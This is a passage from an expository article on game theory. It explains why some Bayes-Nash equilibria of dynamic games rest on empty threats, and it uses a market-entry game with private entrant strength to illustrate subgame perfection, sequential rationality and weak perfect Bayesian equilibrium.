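# Perfect Bayesian and subgame-perfect equilibrium: why some Bayes-Nash equilibria of dynamic games are unstable

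## Games played in turn with private information

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. In a dynamic game, the participants, or players, move in turn, and often one of them knows something that another does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows its condition, but the buyer may not. The usual starting point for predicting play in such a game is Bayes-Nash equilibrium, a list of plans, one per player, such that no player expects to gain by switching plans while the others keep theirs.

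Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires only that each player's plan be optimal at the start of the game, given the others' plans. An equilibrium can therefore depend on a planned move that the player would not want to make if the time came, as long as play never reaches that point. From the 1960s onwards, game theorists proposed stricter concepts to exclude such equilibria. The best known are subgame-perfect equilibrium and perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

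### An entry game

A firm (the entrant) is deciding whether to enter a market where another firm (the incumbent) has a monopoly. The entrant is either strong or weak, with probability 1/2 each. It knows its own strength, but the incumbent knows only the probabilities. If the entrant stays out, the game ends. If it enters, the incumbent sees the entry but not the entrant's strength, and either accommodates the entrant or fights it. The payoffs are as follows, with the entrant's first.

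| Entrant | Out | In, incumbent accommodates | In, incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Weak, first version | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Weak, second version | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |

The two versions differ only in the incumbent's payoff from fighting a weak entrant. In the first version this payoff is 0, so the incumbent does better by accommodating the entrant, however strong it is. In the second it is 2, so an incumbent that knew the entrant was weak would prefer to fight.

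Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. Bonanno (2015) describes the tree as a set of points, or nodes, connected by arrows, with a single starting node (the root) and exactly one route from the root to any other node. At each node where play continues, either a player picks one of the outgoing arrows or a chance move picks one with known probabilities. Where play stops, the tree shows a payoff for each player. In the entry game, the root is a chance move that determines whether the entrant is strong or weak. Each outcome leads to a node where the entrant chooses either Out, which ends the game, or In, which leads to a node for the incumbent.

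The incumbent therefore has two nodes, one after a strong firm has entered and one after a weak firm has, and it cannot tell them apart. These nodes form one information set, so the incumbent has to choose the same action at both. The entrant knows its own strength, so each of its nodes is an information set by itself. Ignorance of another player's move works in the same way. Bonanno prints exams on white and pink paper to discourage copying, and a student who has not studied cannot be sure that the questions differ. The nodes after "two versions" and "one version in two colours" are then in one information set, and the student must decide whether to copy without knowing which choice Bonanno made.

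Two nodes can share an information set only if neither comes after the other and the player has the same actions at both, since different actions would reveal which node the player had reached. Nearly all of the theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or what they did.

The payoffs are utilities, and how they are scaled matters when a game includes chance moves. In a card game of Bonanno's, one pair of strategies gives a player a 1/3 chance of losing $9 and a 2/3 chance of winning $9. The expected gain is $3, but a cautious player might prefer a sure $2. The payoffs must reflect such attitudes to risk, so that a player always prefers the gamble with the higher expected payoff.

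### Plans for every contingency

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies one action for each of the player's information sets. The entrant has two information sets with two actions at each, so it has four strategies: both types enter, neither does, only the strong type does, or only the weak type does. The incumbent has two strategies, to accommodate after entry or to fight. The number of strategies grows quickly in larger games. A player with three information sets that have three, two and four actions has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 strategies.

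A strategy must specify what a player would do even at points that her own earlier choices rule out. Bonanno gives three justifications. A careful player may want to plan for her own mistakes in carrying out the strategy. She may be writing instructions for someone else, who could also make mistakes. Or the strategy may represent what her opponents believe she would do. The third justification is the relevant one in the entry game, because an entrant stays out based on what it expects to happen if it enters. If the incumbent's strategy did not specify a response to entry, we could not check whether staying out was sensible.

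A strategy profile specifies one strategy for each player. Together with the chance probabilities, it determines the probability that play reaches each information set. An information set is on path if that probability is positive and off path if it is zero. For example, the incumbent's information set is off path when both types of entrant plan to stay out, and on path when either type plans to enter. The outcome of a profile is the probability it gives to each possible end of the game. Off-path plans do not affect the outcome, so "both types stay out, the incumbent would fight" has the same outcome as "both types stay out, the incumbent would accommodate".

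Players may also randomize. A player using a mixed strategy draws one complete plan at random before the game, while a player using a behaviour strategy randomizes separately at each information set. For example, the entrant uses a mixed strategy if it tosses a coin before the game and, whatever its type, enters on heads and stays out on tails. It uses a behaviour strategy if each type tosses its own coin when its turn comes. An observer would see the same probabilities either way, because only one type ever gets to act.

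Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that this equivalence is general. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state the result in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall. Without perfect recall, a player might choose a or b, forget the choice, and then choose c or d. One coin tossed before the game can produce "a then c" half the time and "b then d" the other half, but separate tosses at the two moves would sometimes produce "a then d". With perfect recall, theorists can work with behaviour strategies alone and look at one information set at a time.

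### Harsanyi's types

A real firm considering entry is strong or weak because of its existing costs, which its rival does not know, and not because of a lottery held just beforehand. Game theory long had little to say about such cases of incomplete information, where players do not fully know the rules of the game, including one another's payoffs. It dealt mostly with imperfect information, where players know the rules but have not seen every earlier move. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist Harsanyi (1967) traced the difficulty of analyzing incomplete information to an infinite regress. What player 1 does depends on what she thinks player 2's payoffs are, on what she thinks player 2 thinks her own payoffs are, on what she thinks player 2 thinks she thinks, and so on without end.

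Harsanyi's solution was to add a lottery to the start of the game. A player's type consists of everything private to her, about both payoffs and beliefs. Chance draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution that all of them know, and each player learns only her own type. Everybody knows the rules of this new game, but each player sees only part of the chance move. Incomplete information has therefore become imperfect information, which the theory could already handle. In Harsanyi's example of two competing firms, two random events determine the firms' costs and finances, and two others determine how much each firm finds out about its rival.

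Players still have layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs, but the modeler doesn't have to specify each layer separately. In the entry game, the incumbent believes the entrant is strong with probability 1/2, the entrant knows this, the incumbent knows that the entrant knows it, and every further layer follows from the same probability.

The replacement is legitimate only if each type's beliefs about the other players equal the conditional probabilities that the lottery implies, given that type. Some beliefs fail this test. For example, the incumbent might believe the entrant is strong with probability 1/2, while the entrant is certain that the incumbent puts this probability at 9/10. No lottery that gives this situation a positive probability could produce both beliefs. Harsanyi called such games inconsistent, and argued in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players,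 Part III* (1968) that in consistent games the underlying distribution is essentially unique.

Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, credit the common prior assumption with several foundational results in economics, but also cite critics who consider it "neither plausible nor meaningful" as an account of what players believe. The entry game has a common prior by construction, so differing priors cannot explain what is wrong with its equilibria.

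Reinhard Selten suggested a variant to Harsanyi that is often easier to reason about. Each type becomes a separate player, and a lottery selects which of them will play. The entry game then has three players: a strong entrant, a weak entrant and the incumbent.

### Bayes-Nash equilibrium and Bayes' rule

With types in place, a strategy consists of a plan for each type. A strategy profile is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if every type's plan is a best reply to the other players' strategies, judged from the start of the game with the probabilities that this type assigns to the others' types. In symbols, let $\theta_i$ be player $i$'s type, $\theta_{-i}$ the types of the others, $\sigma$ the strategy profile and $u_i$ player $i$'s payoff. Then for every player $i$, every type $\theta_i$ and every alternative plan $s_i$,

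$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,u_i\big(\theta,\sigma_i(\theta_i),\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,u_i\big(\theta,s_i,\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})\big).$$

*Multistage Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli 2026) uses an equivalent definition. Each player chooses a strategy for all her types before chance draws any of them, and a table lists the expected payoffs for each combination of strategies. The Bayes-Nash equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria of that table, the cells in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968) that the equilibria of the two games correspond in both directions.

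The definitions agree because a player's expected payoff before the draw is an average over her types, weighted by their probabilities, so a better plan for any type with positive probability would raise it. Harsanyi noted that a type with probability zero has no weight in the average, so a bad plan for that type doesn't lower her expected payoff. The suspect equilibria of dynamic games depend on a similar exception for moves with probability zero.

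Types are private, but other players often see the actions, and an action can reveal information about the player's type. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a type given an observed action is the prior probability of the type times the probability that this type takes the action, divided by the total probability of the action.

Battigalli works this out for a tiny version of poker. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King, and each player gets one card, so there are six equally likely deals. Player 1 either gives up and loses 1, or bids. After a bid, player 2 either folds and loses 1, or calls, and then the higher card wins 2 from the other player. In equilibrium player 1 always bids with a King or a Queen and bluffs with a Jack one time in three. Now suppose that player 2 holds the Queen and sees a bid. Player 1 must have the Jack or the King, and before the bid these were equally likely.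 Afterwards the probability of the Jack is

$$\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac16}{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac16+1\cdot\tfrac16}=\frac14 .$$

Calling therefore gives player 2 an expected payoff of 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding, so player 2 is willing to randomize. If player 2 calls one time in three, player 1 is indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing.

The denominator in this calculation is the probability that player 1 bids. If no type of player 1 ever bids under a strategy profile, the formula becomes 0/0, and Bayes' rule cannot be used to infer player 1's type from a bid.

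### Two equilibria in both versions

The table below gives the expected payoffs in the entry game before chance draws the entrant's type, again with the entrant's first.

| Entrant's strategy | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights, first version | Incumbent fights, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Only strong in | 0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
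| Only weak in | 0.5, 1.5 | −1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Both types in | 1, 1 | −1.5, −0.5 | −1.5, 0.5 |

Both versions have a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which both types enter and the incumbent accommodates. Each type of entrant gets 1, and would get 0 by staying out. Since both types enter, entry reveals nothing, and the incumbent still believes the entrant is strong with probability 1/2. The incumbent gets 1 by accommodating, but fighting would give it −1/2 in the first version and 1/2 in the second, where the gain from beating a weak entrant doesn't offset the loss against a strong one.

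"Both types stay out, the incumbent would fight" is also a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of both versions. Because the incumbent would fight, a strong entrant would get −1 by entering and a weak one −2, so both prefer to stay out and get 0. The incumbent gets 2. It would still get 2 if it planned to accommodate instead, because nobody enters, so fighting is a best reply. Battigalli remarks that Bayes-Nash equilibrium permits choices that do not maximize a player's payoff at points that equilibrium play does not reach.

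There are no other equilibria in which everybody's choice is certain, because both types of entrant do best to enter if the incumbent accommodates and to stay out if it fights. But the incumbent need not be certain to fight. If it would fight with probability q, entering is worth 1 − 2q to a strong entrant and 1 − 3q to a weak one, so staying out is optimal for both types when q is at least 1/2. In all these equilibria, the entrant gets 0, the incumbent gets 2, and no fight takes place.

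## Empty threats in Bayes-Nash equilibrium and what subgame perfection removes

In the first version of the entry game, the incumbent does worse by fighting than by accommodating, whichever type enters. Yet the plan to fight keeps both types out of the market and is part of a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

### A threat that costs nothing

A player's expected payoff weights the payoff at each possible end of the game by its probability. If $p(z\mid\sigma)$ is the probability that play ends at $z$ under the strategy profile $\sigma$, player $i$ expects

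$$u_i(\sigma)=\sum_z p(z\mid\sigma)\,u_i(z).$$

When an information set is off path, every terminal node after it has probability zero, so the player who moves there can plan any action without changing their expected payoff.

The incumbent loses less by planning to fight as entry becomes less likely. Suppose that each type of entrant enters with a small probability ε. In the first version, the incumbent's expected payoff is 2 − ε if it plans to accommodate and 2 − 2.5ε if it plans to fight, so planning to fight lowers its expected payoff by 1.5ε. This loss is 0.15 if one entrant in ten enters, 0.015 if one in a hundred does, and zero if none do.

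The entrant's calculation has no such factor. An entrant considers its payoff from entering, which the incumbent's plan changes by 2 for a strong entrant and 3 for a weak one. The threat is therefore enough to keep the entrant out, and it doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff because the incumbent never has to carry it out. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) credits Reinhard Selten with the key insight that two irrational plans can each make the other look rational. Staying out looks rational because the incumbent plans to fight, and planning to fight looks rational because nobody enters.

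The same reasoning gives a general result. Take any information set $h$ of player $i$, let $P(h)$ be the probability that play reaches it, and split the expected payoff in two:

$$u_i(\sigma)=P(h)\,E[u_i\mid h]+\big(1-P(h)\big)\,E[u_i\mid \text{not } h].$$

With perfect recall, a change in what player $i$ does at $h$ and afterwards affects only $E[u_i\mid h]$. If $P(h)$ is positive and the player has a better way to continue from $h$, switching to it raises her total expected payoff, so the original profile was not an equilibrium. If $P(h)$ is zero, her payoff after $h$ has no weight in that total, and the equilibrium condition doesn't restrict her plan there. Nash equilibrium therefore requires optimal play only at information sets that are reached with positive probability.

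Bayes-Nash equilibrium also places no constraint on what a type with probability zero does, but the initial lottery fixes that probability. In the entry game, the players' own plans determine the probability of entry, and the threat to fight reduces it to zero.

Game theorists call such a plan an empty threat. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) describes how it can fail. The other player knows that carrying out the threat would hurt the player who made it, and so may deviate on purpose, expecting that player to back down.

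### What "unstable" means

Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, treats an equilibrium as an agreement that players might reach before the game but that no court would enforce. Suppose the two firms agree that the entrant will stay out and that the incumbent would fight if it entered. The entrant reasons that once it had entered, the incumbent would do better by accommodating and would have no way to bind itself to fight. So the entrant enters. An equilibrium is unstable in this sense if some player has reason to abandon it after thinking through the consequences of deviating.

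An equilibrium can also be called unstable if players who adjust their behaviour over time would not return to it after a disturbance, or if a population that follows it could not resist a few newcomers who behave differently. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who introduced strategic stability as a formal concept in 1986, kept it separate from this dynamic and evolutionary stability. An equilibrium can be stable in one sense but not the other. For example, a thousand towns might each have an incumbent that plans to fight and a potential entrant that stays out every year. No incumbent ever has to act on its plan, so none discovers that the plan is a mistake. The pattern could last indefinitely, even though a single entrant who thought it through would break it. Van Damme also confines the analysis to reasoning, but allows that learning and evolution may matter more in economic life.

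An equilibrium can also be disappointing without being unstable. Hillas and Kohlberg give a game in which two players choose simultaneously and get 10 each if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 1 each if they coordinate on another, and nothing if they fail to match. The equilibrium worth 1 is worse for both players, but it is self-enforcing because a player who switches alone gets 0 and the other player has no later move to respond. In the entry game, the equilibrium with the threat is unstable even though it does not lower the firms' total payoff, which is 2 whether the entrant stays out or enters and the incumbent accommodates. The incumbent even prefers that equilibrium.

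### Backward induction with a known entrant

Now suppose everyone knows the entrant is strong. Each firm then has one decision node, and the payoffs are as follows, with the entrant's first.

| Entrant | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| In | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The threat still belongs to a Nash equilibrium of this table. If the incumbent would fight, the entrant does best to stay out, and if the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans. But the table hides the order of moves. Backward induction uses that order, starting from the end of the tree:

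1. After entry, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it accommodates.
2. Replace the incumbent's node with the payoffs that follow from this choice, (1, 1).
3. The entrant now compares 0 from staying out with 1 from entering, so it enters.

Subgame perfection leaves only the profile "enter, accommodate". It also rules out threats to fight with any positive probability q, because the incumbent's payoff after entry would be 1 − 2q, which is highest when q is zero.

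The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had reasoned backwards through games in the 1910s, and economists had long made this particular argument informally. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, recalls that Chicago economists such as John McGee argued that a monopolist could not keep rivals out by threatening a price war, because the war would hurt the monopolist more than sharing the market would. In Rasmusen's own example, a market is worth 300 to a monopolist and 100 in total to two firms that share it equally, while a price war brings in nothing. Once a rival has entered, the incumbent gets 50 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights, and the 300 it used to earn no longer affects its choice.

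If an incumbent can bind itself in advance, Rasmusen recommends writing that commitment into the tree as an earlier move. In the game with a known strong entrant, suppose the incumbent first chooses whether to commit to fighting. If it commits, the entrant would get −1 by entering, so it stays out and the incumbent gets 2. If it doesn't commit, the entrant enters and the incumbent gets 1. Backward induction now predicts that the incumbent commits and never has to fight. The added move makes the threat credible, but the modeler has to justify it by pointing to something real, such as a contract or an investment that the incumbent cannot undo.

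Rasmusen's analysis of nuisance lawsuits shows the procedure over more stages. A plaintiff with a weak case can pay to file a suit and then demand a settlement. If the defendant refuses, the plaintiff either drops the case or goes to trial. Suppose, for illustration, that filing costs $1,000, a trial costs each side $5,000, and the plaintiff has a one in ten chance of winning $20,000. At the last stage, a trial would bring in $2,000 on average but cost the plaintiff $5,000, so the plaintiff drops the case. The defendant foresees this and refuses to pay anything, no matter how much a trial would hurt them. The plaintiff foresees the refusal and never files.

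If the plaintiff instead pays the lawyer's $5,000 in advance, with no refund, a trial at the last stage brings in $2,000 at no further cost, so the plaintiff will go to trial. The defendant would lose $7,000 at trial on average, counting legal fees, so the defendant accepts any demand up to that amount. The plaintiff therefore files the suit, spending $6,000 and collecting $7,000. Paying early makes going to trial the plaintiff's best action at the final node, which changes every earlier choice.

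### Subgames

Backward induction as described so far needs every information set to be a single node, so that the player who moves there knows what has happened. Selten extended the idea in 1965, in a two-part German article about a market with few sellers and slowly adjusting demand. He used subgames, which are parts of the tree that could be played as games in their own right. A subgame starts at a node that forms an information set by itself (or at a chance move), contains everything that follows that node, and includes either all or none of the nodes in each information set. The whole game counts as a subgame of itself, and the others are called proper subgames.

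A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) justifies this requirement on the grounds that once play has reached a subgame, the rest of the tree no longer affects what the players can get. An agreement for the whole game can therefore hold only if the part covering that subgame would hold on its own.

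When the entrant is known to be strong, the game has one proper subgame, which starts at the incumbent's node after entry. Only the incumbent moves in this subgame, so its Nash equilibrium is the incumbent's best action. Fighting is not the best action, so subgame perfection rules it out and gives the same answer as backward induction.

The definition also covers subgames in which players move without seeing each other's choices. In a game of Hillas and Kohlberg's, player 1 can end the game at once, with payoffs (5, 4), or continue. If she continues, both players choose at the same moment, with these payoffs:

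| Player 1 | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Centre | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 ends it immediately because player 2 plans to toss a coin between Left and Centre. Against the coin toss, continuing would give player 1 an average of 4 from Up or 3.5 from Down, less than the 5 she gets by ending the game. But no equilibrium of the subgame includes the coin toss. If player 2 tossed the coin, player 1 would choose Up, and then player 2 would prefer Left. The equilibria of the subgame give player 1 8, 7 or 6, all more than 5, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium she continues.

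To find subgame-perfect equilibria, one starts with the smallest subgames, replaces each with the expected payoffs of one of its equilibria, and works back to the root. Hillas and Kohlberg explain why the result is an equilibrium in every subgame. If it were not, there would be a smallest subgame in which some player could do better by changing her strategy. But her choices in all the subgames inside that one are already optimal, and her remaining actions are optimal given those choices.

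The equilibria used in this procedure may involve randomizing. Bonanno works through a game in which player 1 decides which of two small games players 2 and 3 will play, and neither small game has an equilibrium without randomizing. The randomized equilibria give player 1 expected payoffs of 1.125 and 1, so she chooses the game with the higher payoff. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomize, so the procedure can always be completed, and every finite game has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

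A game may have several subgame-perfect equilibria, as in Hillas and Kohlberg's example, where player 1's payoff can be 8, 7 or 6 depending on the equilibrium. When every information set is a single node and no payoffs tie, there is exactly one.

When players have infinitely many actions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium may depend on how an indifferent player chooses, or may not exist. In an example of van Damme's, player 1 picks a number x between 0 and 1, and player 2 sees it and picks a number y between 0 and 1. Player 1 gets xy and player 2 gets (1 − x)y. For any x below 1, player 2's best choice is y = 1, which gives player 1 a payoff of x, so player 1 wants x as high as possible. At x = 1, player 2 gets 0 whatever y is. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium player 2 must still choose y = 1 there, because otherwise player 1 would keep moving x closer to 1 without ever having a best choice.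 Other games with continuous choices have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though their payoffs are well behaved.

Subgame perfection can also remove profiles that no player has reason to abandon. In another of Rasmusen's games, Smith chooses a large or small disk, and Jones sees the choice and then picks a disk too. Both gain from choosing the same size, and they gain most if both choose Large. In one Nash equilibrium, Smith chooses Large and Jones plans to choose Large whatever Smith does. This profile is not subgame perfect, because Jones would do better to choose Small if Smith did. But Smith has nothing to gain by choosing Small, and the same outcome survives in an equilibrium where Jones plans to match Smith's choice. In another Nash equilibrium, Jones plans to choose Small whatever Smith does, so Smith chooses Small and both end up with less. Correcting Jones's plan in this case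 also changes the outcome, to both choosing Large.

Backward induction also assumes that players keep expecting rational play from someone who has just made an irrational move, an assumption many game theorists dispute. This objection matters little in the entry game with a known entrant, because the incumbent's best action after entry doesn't depend on what it thinks of the entrant.

### Why the threat survives when the entrant's strength is private

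Once the lottery over the entrant's type is restored, the only subgame is the whole game, which starts at the root. A subgame cannot start at either of the incumbent's nodes, because the two nodes form one information set. The strong entrant's node is an information set by itself, but the part of the tree that follows it contains the incumbent's node after strong entry and not the one after weak entry, so starting a subgame there would split the incumbent's information set. The same is true of the weak entrant's node.

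The test therefore requires only a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. Every Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the entry game is subgame perfect, including those in which the incumbent would fight with a probability anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

In the first version, this result holds even though the incumbent should accommodate whatever it believes about the entrant's strength. If it thought the entrant was weak with probability μ, it would expect μ − 1 from fighting, which is never more than 0, and 1 from accommodating. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a similar example in which the incumbent gets 50 from sharing the market and 0 or 1 from a fight, depending on the entrant's strength. He says the implausible equilibrium survives "by a technicality".

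Bonanno describes the problem as a difference between a choice and a strategy. Fighting is strictly worse than accommodating as a choice after entry, but not as a strategy chosen before the game, because both strategies give the incumbent 2 if nobody enters. This suggests the simple repair of forbidding weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. The repair works in the first version of the entry game but has no effect in the second, where planning to fight does better than planning to accommodate if only weak firms enter.

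Hillas and Kohlberg show that deleting dominated strategies is also inadequate as a general principle. Their game with the coin toss has no dominated strategies, yet backward induction removes some of its equilibria. Repeating the deletion until no dominated strategy remains doesn't work either, because the result can depend on the order. In one of their examples, player 1 has two dominated strategies, and which one is deleted first determines whether player 2 has a reason to go left or right. Player 1 gets a payoff of 2 in one case and 1 in the other.

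Subgame perfection can also fail to remove an empty threat when there is no private information. Van Damme adds a third action to a game much like the one with a known entrant. A similar change to the entry game would let a strong entrant buy its equipment from either of two suppliers. This choice affects nobody's payoff, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the supplier. If the tree gives the entrant three actions at a single node (stay out, enter with supplier A, enter with supplier B), the incumbent again has two nodes in one information set. The game then has no proper subgame, so subgame perfection does not remove the empty threat.

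A modeler can repair this case by redrawing the tree so that the entrant first chooses In or Out and then, if it is in, chooses a supplier. Both of the incumbent's nodes now follow from the single node after In, so a subgame starts there and subgame perfection rules out the threat. Awkwardly, this result depends on which of two apparently equivalent trees the modeler draws.

Redrawing no longer works with private types. The entrant knows its strength before it decides, so the chance move has to come before the entry decision, and no single node represents "a firm has entered". If neither firm knew the entrant's strength, the modeler could put the chance move after entry. A subgame would then start at the chance move, and the incumbent would accommodate in both versions, as it does whenever entry reveals nothing about the entrant's type. If the entrant had to reveal its strength on entering,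 the incumbent's two nodes would be separate information sets, each starting its own subgame. The incumbent would then accommodate both types in the first version and fight only the weak type in the second. Subgame perfection becomes ineffective when one firm knows the type and the other doesn't. Hillas and Kohlberg similarly note that after adding a chance move that only one player observes, one can hardly find a way to draw the game in which subgame perfection excludes anything.

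Selten acknowledged in his 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, that the 1965 definition does not remove all the difficulties with unreached parts of a game. He had called equilibria that meet this definition "perfect", but now judged that use of the word premature. He renamed them "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter concept.

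Selten's device of treating each type as a separate player does not solve the problem, because it only relabels the entrant's nodes. The incumbent still cannot tell its own two nodes apart, so the tree has no more subgames than before. The threat remains part of a Nash equilibrium of the resulting three-player game, for the same reasons as before.

Splitting a player into types ensures that each type's plan is optimal for that type. In this equilibrium, both types of entrant respond optimally to the threat, and the bad plan belongs to the incumbent, which has only one type. To exclude that plan, an equilibrium concept must restrict the incumbent's choice at its information set, even when nobody is expected to enter. In general, this requires specifying the probability the incumbent assigns to each of its two nodes.

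## Sequential rationality as optimal action at every information set

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, supplied the missing probabilities by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. They required every decision to belong to a plan that is optimal for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs about how play reached that decision.

### Assessments

A system of beliefs μ assigns a probability to each node of every information set, with the probabilities in each set adding up to 1. An assessment is a strategy profile σ together with a system of beliefs μ. Bonanno (2010) explains in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium* that the strategy profile gives a player's expectations about future moves, and the system of beliefs gives the player's opinion about past ones. The entrant relies on the incumbent's strategy because it decides before the incumbent replies,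 while the incumbent relies on μ because the entry has already happened.

Suppose play has reached an information set $h$ where player $i$ moves. Let $p(z\mid x,\sigma)$ be the probability that play ends at $z$ if it continues from node $x$ and everyone follows σ. This is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the route from $x$ to $z$. Player $i$ then expects

$$u_i(h\mid\sigma,\mu)=\sum_{x\in h}\mu(x)\sum_{z}p(z\mid x,\sigma)\,u_i(z).$$

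The inner sum is the expected payoff if the true node is $x$, and the outer sum averages over the nodes using the player's beliefs.

In an example from Bonanno's textbook, player 2 chooses d or e, and player 3 moves next without seeing the choice. Player 3 can take a safe action that gives a payoff of 1 or a risky one that gives 3 after d and 0 after e. If player 3 thinks d and e are equally likely, the risky action has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5. Taking the risky action with probability 1/5 and the safe one otherwise has an expected payoff of only 1/5 × 1.5 + 4/5 × 1 = 1.1, so it is not optimal given those beliefs.

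An assessment is sequentially rational if no player could do better at any information set by switching to another strategy. In symbols, for every player $i$, every information set $h$ of that player and every alternative strategy $\tau_i$,

$$u_i\big(h\mid(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}),\mu\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(h\mid(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i}),\mu\big).$$

Sequential rationality requires each plan to be optimal assuming that play has reached the information set $h$, however unlikely that is. Nash equilibrium instead weights the payoff after $h$ by $P(h)$, the probability of reaching $h$.

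### Checking one action at a time

The definition requires comparing whole strategies, and there can be many of them. The player in the earlier example, with three, two and four actions at her three information sets, has 23 alternatives to any given strategy, but only 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 ways to change a single action. By the one-deviation principle, if no single change helps at the information set where the player makes it, no combination of changes helps either. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the principle to the statistician David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the study of how one person should make a sequence of decisions.

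The argument for a finite game works backwards. Suppose a player at $h$ has a better plan than the original one. At a last information set where the two plans differ, we replace the better plan's action with the original action. This does not lower the player's payoff, because no single change from the original plan helps at that information set. Repeating this step restores the whole original plan without ever lowering the payoff, so the other plan cannot have been better.

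In this argument, the player judges the single change with the beliefs she would hold at the later information set, but compares the whole plans with the beliefs she holds at $h$. The two judgements agree only if the later beliefs follow from the earlier ones.

Bonanno gives a game where they don't. Player 1 chooses a or b, and player 2 does not see which. Player 2 can stop or continue, and if she continues, she chooses e or f. If player 1 chose a, player 2 gets 1 by stopping, 0 by continuing with e and 2 by continuing with f. If player 1 chose b, she gets 1 by continuing with e and 0 by continuing with f. Suppose player 1 plays a, and player 2 plans to stop but would choose e if she had continued. At her first information set she is sure that player 1 chose a, but at her second she would be sure that player 1 chose b.

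She cannot gain by changing her action at only one information set. At the second, she believes player 1 chose b, so e is better than f. At the first, she believes player 1 chose a and expects to choose e later, so she would get 0 from continuing and 1 from stopping. But against a, continuing and then choosing f would give her 2. Her plan is therefore not a best reply to player 1's strategy, and the profile is not a Nash equilibrium. This happens because her belief about player 1's choice changes when she continues, even though her own decision gives her no information about that choice.

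Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, gave a weak consistency condition on beliefs that is sufficient to prevent this. Andrés Perea weakened it further in *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002) and proved that the weaker condition, updating consistency, is also necessary for the principle to hold whatever the payoffs. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, uses a similar condition. When a player moves from one of her information sets to her next, she must update her belief about the others' strategies by the usual formula for conditional probability, provided her earlier belief gave the next information set a positive probability. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, uses a version for games where everyone sees past actions, which requires that a player's own action not affect her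 beliefs about the others' types.

In the entry game, the incumbent and each type of entrant move only once, so checking single actions is enough whatever the incumbent believes.

### Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Sequential rationality doesn't say where the beliefs come from. An incumbent could see weak firms enter every time and still be certain that each entrant was strong. The least one can add is that beliefs must be correct wherever the strategies determine them. If $P(x)$ is the probability that play reaches node $x$ from the root under σ, then

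$$\mu(x)=\frac{P(x)}{P(h)}\qquad\text{whenever } P(h)>0.$$

A weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or weak PBE, is a sequentially rational assessment whose beliefs satisfy Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path. Off the path, the player may hold any belief. Some authors, including Bonanno, call it weak sequential equilibrium, a name that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2*, considers old-fashioned.

The strategy profile in a weak PBE is always a Nash equilibrium. At each on-path information set, the player's beliefs are the true conditional probabilities, so a plan that is optimal under those beliefs is actually optimal. Nash equilibrium requires only this on-path optimality. Weak PBE also requires that, at each off-path information set, some belief makes the player's plan from there on optimal. Every finite game has at least one weak PBE.

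This extra requirement rules out the incumbent's threat to fight in the first version of the entry game. Whatever the incumbent believes, it does better by accommodating, so fighting with positive probability is never optimal. This eliminates all the equilibria in which the entrant stays out. In the only weak PBE, both types enter and the incumbent accommodates.

The requirement also handles the example in which the entrant can buy equipment from either of two suppliers, where the subgame-perfect equilibria depended on how the modeler drew the tree. The incumbent gets 1 by accommodating a strong entrant and −1 by fighting, whichever supplier it thinks the entrant chose, so it accommodates in either tree.

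### The second version and the two-thirds threshold

In the second version, the incumbent gets 2 from fighting a weak entrant. If it assigns probability μ to the weak type, it expects

$$2\mu-(1-\mu)=3\mu-1$$

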